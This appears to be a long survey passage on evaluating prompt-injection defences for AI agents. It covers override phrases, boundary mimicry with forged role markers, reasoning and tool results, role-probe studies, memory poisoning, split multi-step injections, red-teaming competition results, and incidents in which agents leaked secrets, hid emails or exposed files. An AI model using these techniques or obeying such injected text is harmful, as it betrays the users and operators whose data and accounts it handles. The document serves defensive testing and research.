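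InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. To find its biases, they fed an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. No single token is an attack, so every flagged token was a false alarm that showed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from these tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it classified as harmless rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. Its average accuracy over the three tests was 83.5%, against 63.8% for ProtectAIv2, the best earlier open-source detector, a relative gain of 30.8%. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version, gives the gain as 30.4%.

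Newer detectors vary in how often they flag harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general-purpose safety models on NotInject. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, raised no false alarms. As with LlamaGuard3, a perfect score on harmless text means little without knowing how many attacks the same model catches.

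Removing the bias towards trigger words did not make PIGuard reliable inside an agent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran AgentDojo's tools without any injections and gave the harmless results to fifteen detectors. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, including a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. If a single alarm were enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of tasks. Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of the same results.

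Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. This is probably because PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. A detector can therefore do well on a test because the test resembles its training data, and override phrases are among the most common attacks a developer could train on.

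The same thing can happen when developers train the main model to resist injections. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that such defences can react to where a text appears, to words common in attacks, or to an unfamiliar topic, rather than to the text's purpose. High rejection rates on attacks can hide these errors. Testers can expose them by pairing each override phrase with harmless text that uses the same words, such as a question about whether to ignore a compiler warning. If the system rejects both, it is probably reacting to the shared words.

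### What an override test is good for

Override phrases remain useful as a regression test, which checks that a software change has not broken something that used to work. A few dozen attempts cost almost nothing, so a developer can run them whenever the model, system prompt or filter changes. Any failure is serious because it means an unskilled person could attack the system with the best-known phrase in the field. It may also mean that a filter was switched off by accident. Weak models do fail such tests. In LLMail-Inject, direct instructions worked against Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, while GPT-4o-mini usually required text that seemed to fit the user's task.

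Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because most systems that are vulnerable would pass too. Suppose half of all systems have a serious weakness to injection, and 95% of those still resist override phrases because their developers trained them to. Suppose also that every system without such a weakness passes. A failure then proves that a system is vulnerable, but a pass only lowers the probability that it is vulnerable from 50% to about 49%.

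The overall ASR should also exclude results from override phrases. If 900 override phrases all fail and 30 of 100 other injections succeed, the combined ASR per attempt is 3%, even though the ASR for the other injections is 30%.

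## Boundary mimicry, or text that imitates the system's own messages

Boundary mimicry, called structural spoofing in PIAtlas, is text shaped to look like part of the system. In the email competition, it was the most common addition to a plain instruction. CrowdStrike, which sells detection products, put it first in its July 2026 list of what red teams should test beyond "ignore previous instructions".

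### Why models trust the form of a conversation

Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given a sum might reply with another sum. Users worked around this by writing prompts as a script, with a speaker's name before each line, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced the names with role tags, markers that the chat software adds around each message, and trained models on conversations in that format. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts how the tags gradually came to serve more purposes. They now indicate whose instructions take priority, which text may be hostile, which words are the model's own, and whether the model should be reasoning or answering.

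In ordinary conversations, a message's tag and its style almost always agree. Text tagged as the user's sounds like a request, and text tagged as the model's reasoning sounds like reasoning. A model can therefore learn to rely on either one to identify who wrote a message, and an attacker can copy the style without being the user.

Boundary mimicry can succeed because of a fault in the application or in the model. The application is at fault if it converts attacker-written text that spells out a marker into the real marker, since the model then receives a genuine boundary where the attacker chose to put it. The model is at fault if it treats text as authoritative merely because it resembles a trusted message. Fixing the application doesn't correct the model's fault, so a tester who finds a successful injection needs to establish which fault caused it.

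### The five published varieties

Damianakis and Psounis divide the class by the trusted element that the text imitates.

| Variety | What the text imitates | Weakness that a test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | The labels and separators between parts of a prompt | The model accepts a boundary that appears inside untrusted text |
| Control tokens | The reserved markers of a chat format | The application passes them through as real markers, or the model obeys lookalikes |
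| Structured-data disguise | Trusted data, or a notice addressed to the model, with a tag or field name to match | The model grants authority because of a field's name or layout |
| Fabricated dialogue | Earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's own replies or reasoning | The model relies on a history that never took place |
| Counterfeit tool results | The output of a tool | The agent acts on a result that no tool returned |

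Control tokens differ between model families, so a test written for one model may reveal little about another. Fake dialogue and fake tool results are easier to check, because the application has a record of the real conversation and every tool call, which a tester can compare with what the agent relied on.

### Role confusion inside the model

An agent that obeys a forged user message may have mistaken it for a real one, or may have recognised it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Its behaviour looks the same either way, so Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish the two cases by measuring how models internally represent the source of a text.

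They took ordinary web text and made five copies of each passage, each wrapped in a different role tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. They then trained a simple linear classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the words were identical under all five tags, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For any piece of text, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as, say, the user's.

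The first trial used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and one conversation about gardening. The probe gave the model's reasoning an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong.

In a larger trial that came closer to indirect injection, Ye and colleagues placed the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as if an agent had read them on a web page. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the average user score was still 76% to 88%, while the tool score never exceeded 20%.

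They conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representation. That is slightly too strong, because the tags had some effect. In one model, changing the tag from user to tool lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6%. But style clearly had much more influence than the tag.

The probe's system score also fell steadily for text that appeared later in the context, and inserting system tags did not restore it. This may explain why models give less priority to the later parts of long system prompts.

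### How well role confusion predicts success

To relate these scores to attack success, Ye and colleagues inserted the same data-stealing command into 212 templates that attributed it to different sources. They put each injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, and measured the user score of the command itself. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by user score. The score also predicted success among those templates alone, so it captured more than the stated source.

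A second experiment used forged reasoning, text written to resemble the model's own reasoning. In chat tests, the forgeries accompanied harmful requests that the models would normally refuse, so these attacks were jailbreaks. They succeeded 61% of the time on average across six models. When another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target's distinctive style, the rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

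Forged reasoning also worked as an indirect injection. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The rewording experiment is good evidence that style causes much of the effect, because the argument stayed the same. The probe is less useful for judging a single attack, since 30% of the attempts in the group with the highest user scores still failed. It also needs access to a model's activations, so outside testers cannot use it on a closed model. They can still copy the experiment's design by keeping the request fixed and changing only its apparent source. If the plain version fails and the disguised one succeeds, the system's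 resistance did not come from reliably identifying the source. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist familiar injections mainly by recognising them, which helps little against an unfamiliar disguise.

### Plain and imitated structure compared

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) provides the clearest behavioural comparison. Its plain injection was an attention-grabbing line followed by the attacker's instruction. The imitating version used the target model's chat format to make the same content look like system and user messages. The paper tested both on AgentDojo, excluding its office work scenarios, and on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

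| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, imitating | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

A tester who used only plain text would have found GLM-4.5 almost invulnerable. Grok-2's rate barely changed on InjecAgent. Chang, Jun and Lee attribute this to its chat format, whose weak separators may confer less authority. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison between the columns is still informative.

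The researchers also wrote a fabricated seven-turn conversation for each attack, in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request. On InjecAgent, these conversations had an average attack success rate of 7.7% when the speakers' names were plain text and 52.3% when the turns had the model's own role markers. Most of the effect there evidently came from the markers rather than the persuasion. On AgentDojo the gap was smaller, with 20.0% for plain text names and 39.0% for role markers.

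ASR alone would miss some of the damage. GPT-oss completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's user tasks without an injection and 19.6% with a plain injection present, even though the attacker achieved their goal only 0.3% of the time. The injections sent the agent on repeated tool-call detours that ended its runs early. A tester therefore also needs to measure utility under attack, the share of user tasks completed correctly while an injection is present.

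Keeping the chat format secret gives only partial protection. Chang, Jun and Lee tried seven chat formats from open models on three closed models. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across those formats was 17.7% on GPT-4o and 24.6% on Grok-3, compared with 6.4% and 8.2% for plain text. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formats did worse on average than plain text, at 5.0% compared with 8.2%. When an imitation fails on a closed model, the tester may have imitated the wrong format.

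### What a general search can miss

A result for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that an adaptive attacker free to use any technique may not fully exploit boundary mimicry. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), write that the model survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts, but in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker was confined to imitating conversation turns.

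As ASRs per scenario, these figures are 40% for the general attacker and 64% for the restricted one. In at least 24% of the scenarios, then, the restricted attacker found a way in that the general one missed. An ideal general search would have done at least as well as the restricted one, because the general attacker was free to write everything that the restricted one wrote. But a real attacker has a limited number of attempts, and may use many of them on other techniques or keep returning to whatever worked first.

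Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system survives a best-effort attacker restricted to class c. If a test covers only the classes in a set S, out of all classes C, then

min over c in S of R(c) ≥ min over c in C of R(c).

The worst result a team observes will therefore look better than the system's true worst case unless S includes the weakest class. The Gemini comparison also shows that making a class available to the attacker doesn't ensure it is tested thoroughly. A general search can show that a system is vulnerable, but if it finds no successful attack, the team still needs a separate run confined to boundary mimicry before concluding that the system resists it.

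This is one comparison on one model, and a larger budget might narrow the gap. It also doesn't show that the model is most vulnerable to imitated turns, since an attacker restricted in a different way might do better.

### The Slack AI error message

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor disclosed a flaw in Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions using a workplace's messages. An attacker with an account in the workspace could post an instruction in a public channel. If a colleague later asked Slack AI for an API key (a secret code that gives software access to a service) kept in a private channel, the assistant could draw on both the message containing the key and the attacker's instruction. Its answer then looked like a loading error with a link to log in again. The link contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. Slack said it had deployed a patch and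 had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The fake error message was aimed at the person reading the reply. PIAtlas would not count it as a technique by itself, because Damianakis and Psounis include only constructions that act on the model. A success check limited to tool calls could also miss the attack, since the leak happened when the user clicked the link. A test for this kind of attack has to examine the reply as the user would see it, including where its links lead.

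### Defences and what they leave untested

The most precise defence is to escape reserved tokens by converting any marker found in untrusted text into ordinary characters. A developer can verify this without attacking the model, by inspecting the tokens that reach it, but the check covers only exact markers. Chang, Jun and Lee randomly altered 10% of the characters in their imitated markers, and the injections still succeeded more often than plain ones on all three models they tested. A filter that removes known markers can therefore pass its own tests while the model still follows injections that use lookalike markers.

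In the same study, two commercial and open-source detectors reduced the attack success rate, but they missed fabricated conversations more often when the conversations had no role markers. The detectors seem to have reacted mainly to the markers. Whenever they flagged a tool result, they also removed all of it, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

Another approach is to keep instructions and outside material in separate channels, so that the application never joins them into one unlabelled string. This prevents mistakes in assembling the prompt and records where each text came from. But the model still processes the channels as one sequence of tokens. The 200 conversations in tool tags effectively tested this defence with every label correct, and the models still represented the text mostly as the user's. Some researchers try to encode each token's source in the model's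 numerical representation of that token. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether such changes separate the roles or only teach the model to recognise more attacks.

Developers can also mark untrusted text, for example by surrounding it with delimiters, as spotlighting does. Chang, Jun and Lee found that on Qwen-3 and Grok-3, imitating injections had a higher ASR with delimiters than plain injections had with no defence. Repeating the user's request or warning the model about injections did not change this. Stronger attackers do even better. In a study cited by Damianakis and Psounis, adaptive attacks on spotlighting reached an ASR of at least 95%. Testing a marking scheme with plain injections shows whether the model recognises the marks, but not whether it still follows them when the marked text contains convincing fake marks.

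The remaining defence is to train the model on the order of authority, so that tool output cannot override a user or operator, but the model may learn the training examples rather than the principle. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. Testing only tool results would have shown only the improvement. Testers therefore need to try the same forged message everywhere untrusted text can enter, including the user's own message.

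Training can also make a model too suspicious. Ye and colleagues point out that a model taught to distrust anything resembling reasoning may start to distrust its own. Harmless material often contains the same structures as an attack. For example, software documentation describes chat formats, and support tickets include conversation transcripts. Testers can add such documents to the test set and check that the agent still reads them correctly.

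## Indirect injection through the material an agent reads

An attacker can place an injection wherever an agent reads text that someone else wrote. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the routes into four groups: data that tools return, such as web pages and emails; images and audio; messages from other agents; and the protocols that connect agents to tools, which can carry malicious tool descriptions. A test plan needs to divide these groups further, because an attacker who can send an email cannot necessarily edit a code repository.

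### The channels a test must include

| Channel | How the attacker's text gets in | What a simple test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address can send a message | Mail from inside the organisation, which the system may trust |
| Web pages | The attacker owns the page, or adds a comment or advertisement to someone else's | Text in the page's code that a browser does not display |
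| Documents | The user opens a file that came from outside | An instruction in one cell of a large spreadsheet |
| Code repositories | The attacker reports a bug, proposes a change or edits a file | File names, configuration files and comments |
| Tool results | The attacker fills in a field, such as a product review, that a tool later returns | Text that appears only when a program runs |
| Memory | An earlier session stored the attacker's text | Effects that begin in a later session |
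| Installed skills | The user installs a package of instructions that an attacker has altered | Instructions from a source the user has already accepted |

Each channel can contain several places for an injection. *INFUSE* tests command-line agents by putting injections in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Its 40 tasks range from debugging to deploying software, and the goals of its 56 attacks include stealing login keys and creating an administrator account. Across 19 models, the ASR per attempt averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The models range from the obsolete GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, so the average doesn't represent any particular generation.

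Terminal output needs its own tests because some of it doesn't exist until the agent runs a command. A scan of the project's files before the task starts could miss an injection that first appears in an error message.

Filters designed for chat gave these agents little protection. On a set of cases that *INFUSE* selected for their high success rates, the ASR was 58.2% with no defence and about 44% with guard models. Defensive instructions in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%, but they also hurt performance on the user's tasks by an amount that varied between models. The rate of open refusal was at most 1.0% for every model. An agent that resists an injection usually carries on working, so the user may get no warning of the attempt.

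### Trust, visibility and the user's task

Where an injection arrives affects what a defence can detect. Three of the nine dimensions that Chang and colleagues use are especially important here: whether the system trusts the source, whether a person would see the text, and whether the attack concerns the user's task.

If a system trusts internal senders, its restrictions on untrusted text don't apply to an attacker inside the organisation. Outsiders can also gain trust by altering a resource the system trusts or by getting a rule into its memory. Treating every source as untrusted would close these routes, but untrusted material often contains the information the user asked for. A tester can see how much a defence depends on trust labels by sending the same injection from a trusted source and an untrusted one.

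A person reviewing a web page won't see an instruction that the browser doesn't display, but an automated detector that reads the page's code can still find it.

Users may wrongly trust a skill they install, and malicious instructions in it may be hard to see. In a case that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in February 2026, a legitimate skill about good security practice was taken from OpenAI's curated collection and then altered to include an instruction for Claude to run a command. The user had chosen to install the skill, and reading the file would not have revealed the instruction because it was written in invisible characters.

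How an injected instruction relates to the user's task matters most for defences that fix a plan in advance and block departures from it, because an attack may use the same actions as the task and so get past them.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack on agents that use the code-sharing site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An attacker posted an injection in a public repository, disguised as an ordinary bug report. When the user asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one.

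Reading code and proposing changes are normal steps in fixing a bug, so a check for unfamiliar types of action would have flagged little. Chang and colleagues also classify the attack as task-preserving, meaning the attacker did not need the repair to fail. The failure was that the same agent could read private code and write in public, with no effective control on the data that passed between them. A test of such an agent has to track where private information ends up as well as which tools the agent calls.

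### The agent red-teaming challenge of 2025

Two large public competitions have measured how well people can attack agents. Gray Swan AI, which sells red-teaming and monitoring tools, ran both competitions with government AI institutes and major developers.

The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks produced a policy violation. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule, for instance by opening another patient's medical records. They didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge made the initial decisions, and human experts could review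 them on appeal.

Participants could attack through the chat or through material the agent read. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Adopting conflicting objectives | 7.0 | none reported | 7.0 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
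| All | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

Overall, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. They also succeeded more often in each of the three categories that included both types, so the mix of categories does not explain the gap. The gap was largest for prohibited actions, where an agent can also do the most immediate damage.

But participants chose which route to use and how much effort to spend on it, so the people and scenarios behind the two columns may differ. A controlled experiment would instead give the same attackers the same goal and assign the route at random.

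Zou and colleagues also calculated these rates per user session, not per attempt. A session evidently held several attempts, because about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The models cannot be ranked by scenario, because participants repeatedly broke every model on every behaviour they targeted.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition dropped direct attacks and made success harder. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, March 2026).

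*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks whether any emails are urgent. An injection in a marketing email is meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

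Most scenarios also required concealment, because the attack only works if the user doesn't notice. A judge model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers chose this threshold from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Users could in principle discover the attack from the record of the agent's tool calls, but the organisers argue that these records are too long and complicated for most people to check.

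Participants made 8,648 successful attacks and broke every model at least once. The attack success rate per attempt varied widely, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results cover 37 scenarios and leave out four from an opening round. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

Vulnerability also depended on what the agent was doing. Across all models, the ASR per attempt was 4.8% for agents with specialised tools, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.2% when operating a computer, about twice its rate with specialised tools. A developer who tests a model in an email assistant should not assume that the result applies to the same model in a browser.

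The concealment rule lowered some models' success rates more than others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the judge. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in an estimated 2% of attempts, and 23.7% of those passed. Gemini was therefore about eight times as vulnerable as Opus if only the action counts, and about 17 times as vulnerable under the competition's rules.

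Testers should report both rates. A transfer takes money out of the user's account whether or not the agent mentions it. But a user who learns of it straight away can call the bank, and a developer can investigate before the attacker tries again.

A single template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, so it was largely a case of scenario framing, the class missing from AgentDojo and three other common agent benchmarks. One participant contributed all 63 successful attacks in this group, so the competition might well have missed the weakness if that person had not entered.

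The organisers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong model.

### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time in the 2025 competition and at most 8.5% of the time in the 2026 one. The competitions differed in too many ways for the drop to show progress.

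| | 2025 challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Success | The agent violates a policy | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceals it |
| Rate | Successes divided by user sessions | Successes divided by attempts, with duplicates removed |
| Models | 22, available or in testing in early 2025 | 13, mostly newer |
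| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |

The choice of denominator alone can change the measured attack success rate several-fold. In the Arena, participants could read an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The Arena's attackers could see the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, but they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. A real attacker would usually know less but might have more time. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off.

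To show progress, researchers would have to test both generations of models in the same scenarios, with equally determined attackers and the same definition of success.

### Injections that wait for a condition

The Arena judged an agent on what it did in the turn when it read the injection. This kind of test cannot detect an attack designed to take effect later.

An invoice might contain a conditional injection that applies only when the user asks to pay it. A tester who asks for a summary will get a correct one and record a failed attack. Some defences miss the injection for the same reason. They give the agent a substitute task, or a question with a known answer, and check for odd behaviour, but neither triggers an injection that depends on a payment request.

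A good test therefore includes one run where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. The second run is needed to check whether the agent attacks regardless of the condition, which is a different fault and easier to detect.

Rehberger's May 2026 disclosure about Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that an ordinary reply from the user can be the condition that triggers an injection. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the user asked Copilot to summarise an apparently normal document about Albert Einstein. Copilot did so and then asked whether the summary had been helpful. A positive or negative answer met the condition, and Copilot saved a malicious instruction to its memory. The instruction persisted into later conversations and influenced replies that contained the user's secrets.

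A test that ended with the summary would have recorded a correct answer and no harmful action. It would have missed that text in a document could lead to a change in long-term memory, with an innocent reply from the user as the only trigger.

### Injections stored in memory

An injection stored in an assistant's memory can return in a later session as trusted guidance, because the application may insert that memory into the system prompt. Defences that examine tool results won't check it there, and the model has been trained to trust the system prompt.

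*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect injection on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant reads and partly stores. After many harmless sessions, the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as a medical condition or a tax return, and the stored instruction tells the assistant to send the user's message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal information in the message reached the attacker.

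The table gives success rates in per cent after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence protecting the memory.

| Type of memory | What it keeps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Items that the assistant decides to save | 85 | 15 |
| Extracted facts | Facts that a separate model takes from each exchange | 80 | 85 |
| Searchable history | Passages from earlier conversations | 85 | 80 |
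| Recent history | As much of the past conversation as fits in the context | 100 | 60 |

GPT-5-mini looked fairly safe with an explicit list and very unsafe with extracted facts, so testers can infer little about one type of memory from results for another. The rates are upper bounds in one respect, because the attacker knew the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. Das and colleagues also used an automated search to refine the email for each topic and type of memory before trying it on new cases.

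The order of the harmless sessions had a surprisingly large effect. When Das and colleagues reshuffled them 20 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for searchable history and 33 for recent history. With recent history, 14 of the 20 runs reached 100% and the others were much lower. A tester who used only one order could easily get a misleading result.

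The study also tested four defences and measured their effect on seven types of ordinary task. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable history.

| Defence | ASR, % | Mean task success, % | Harmonic mean, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5 | 89 | 70 |
| Store nothing from a session that read untrusted material | 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | 88 |
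| Block sending in any session that has used untrusted material or memories | 0 | 71 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of n success rates u₁ to uₙ is n ÷ (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ), and it is taken as 0 if any rate is 0. A very low rate on one task therefore lowers it far more than it lowers an ordinary average. Blocking all sending gave perfect security on this attack, and the ordinary average was still 71%, but the assistant could no longer read an email and then send a reply, which for many users is the main purpose of an email assistant.

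*Trojan Hippo Bench* measures the whole attack at once. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured its stages separately, in a benchmark also known as Sleeper Memory. Their attacker controls a document and wants the assistant to remember something false about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a rule about where to upload files. The attack has to pass three stages, so its overall chance of success is

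P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

In the study's best-known result, false memories caused the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This rate is only the last term of the product, since it covers only cases where the system had already retrieved the memory and the request was related to it.

Attacks meant to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 take an action mostly failed at the writing stage, where the model wrote the false memory in only 6.5% of attempts. For related requests, the system retrieved a written memory 94% of the time, and Sonnet then acted on it 60% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an end-to-end success rate of about 4%. In the study's own end-to-end calculation, the rates for such goals ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% across six models. Sonnet was much more likely to write down false preferences and beliefs, doing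 so in 64.2% of attempts.

Attacks succeeded far less often when later requests were unrelated to the memory, with end-to-end rates of at most 5.0%. A tester who plants a false memory about file uploads and then asks about the weather will therefore probably see nothing wrong, so the follow-up request needs to relate to the memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues also found that how often attacks planted false memories depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of attempts with a memory system modelled on ChatGPT's, but less often with systems modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. A fixed template from an earlier study succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 with the ChatGPT-style system, so a test that used only that template would have made the model look safe.

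Measuring each stage separately shows developers where to act, which a single overall rate cannot do. If the system often writes false memories, it needs limits on what may enter memory. If it writes few but acts on nearly all of them, developers can examine how the model treats what it retrieves.

### Injections divided among sources

An attacker can also split an injection across several pages or documents. Rehberger demonstrated this in August 2025 on Devin, a coding agent that could browse the web. The first web page led Devin to make its files available through a server on its own machine and then visit a second page. The second page led it to open the server to the internet and reveal the address.

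Developers often run local servers, so the first page might have looked harmless to a filter that examined only that page. The danger came from combining the two steps, which Devin did in the course of its work. To catch this, a defence has to track the instructions in earlier sources and check their combined effect. A test has to let the agent reach both sources in one run.

Borealis AI's *StepJack* is a benchmark for attacks of this kind on agents that operate a computer through its screen. It includes one-, two- and three-step attacks on two platforms, a discussion forum and a file-sharing service. The multi-step attacks come with and without urgent language, and the benchmark also varies how the user words the task. Testers can therefore measure whether the number of steps and the urgency affect success. The agent may take 15 actions for each step of the attack, so a three-step attack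 gets up to 45. With a fixed limit of 15, a run might end before the agent reached the last step, and the tester could mistake this for resistance.

Recent models may resist simple versions of these attacks well. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* notes that the published attack success rates of 42% to 98% against computer-using agents come mostly from retired models and from the weakest model in each study. In the paper's own tests, none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

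That result is encouraging but limited. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 140 would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. The attacks used handwritten templates, so the result does not show how the models would fare against an attacker who revised each failed attempt. A multi-step attack can also come from one source, where a filter can check the whole instruction, so only attacks split across several sources test whether a defence can connect them.

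### What counts from the open web cannot show

All of these experiments begin with an injection already in the agent's path. They don't show how often agents meet injections in ordinary use. Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those inputs contain no attack. The expected number of compromises is

inputs read × share containing an injection × ASR per attempt.

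The competitions estimate only the success rate of injections, and only for attackers who were trying to win prizes. If an agent reads 10,000 web pages a month, one page in 100,000 contains an injection, and 1% of injections succeed, the expected number of compromises is 0.001 a month. If one page in 100 contains an injection, the expected number rises to one a month.

Scans of public web pages can help estimate the middle term, but they don't show whether an agent ever read a page containing an injection, or what the agent did next. They also leave out email, private documents and the memories of individual assistants. A scanner that searches for familiar phrases will miss injections written as ordinary requests, and it will count jokes and researchers' demonstrations unless someone sorts the results by intent.

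Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. A rise in detected malicious injections could mean that more people are attacking agents, that one person has copied a template across thousands of pages, or that the scanner has improved. An average over the web is also almost useless for estimating the risk of a targeted attack, since someone who wants a particular company's data can email its assistant directly.

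## Composite attacks and what has been measured about them

Researchers use the word "composite" for three kinds of attack. The first combines several techniques in a single text, such as a forged role label and a false deadline. The second divides the instructions among several sources, as in the two-page attack on the coding agent Devin. The third is a long chain of actions that an agent takes after one injection succeeds.

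Chang and colleagues distinguish a divided attack from a long chain of actions by how many inputs the attacker supplies, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. By this definition, the Devin attack would not count as divided if a single page had held both instructions. Combining several techniques in one text tests whether a system that resists each one separately also resists them together.

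### How many techniques attackers combine

Attacks usually combine techniques. Among the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template has two classes and three techniques. Only 38.3% have a single class, and none has all six.

These figures overstate how elaborate the templates are. Nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation because it contains an instruction, so a template with two classes is usually an instruction plus one other technique. The most common pairs are instruction manipulation with structural spoofing (1,633 templates) and instruction manipulation with social engineering (1,360).

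The ASB benchmark distorts the figures in the other direction. Of its 2,000 repetitive templates, 1,200 have only one class. Without ASB, the share of single-class templates would fall from 38% to about 22%.

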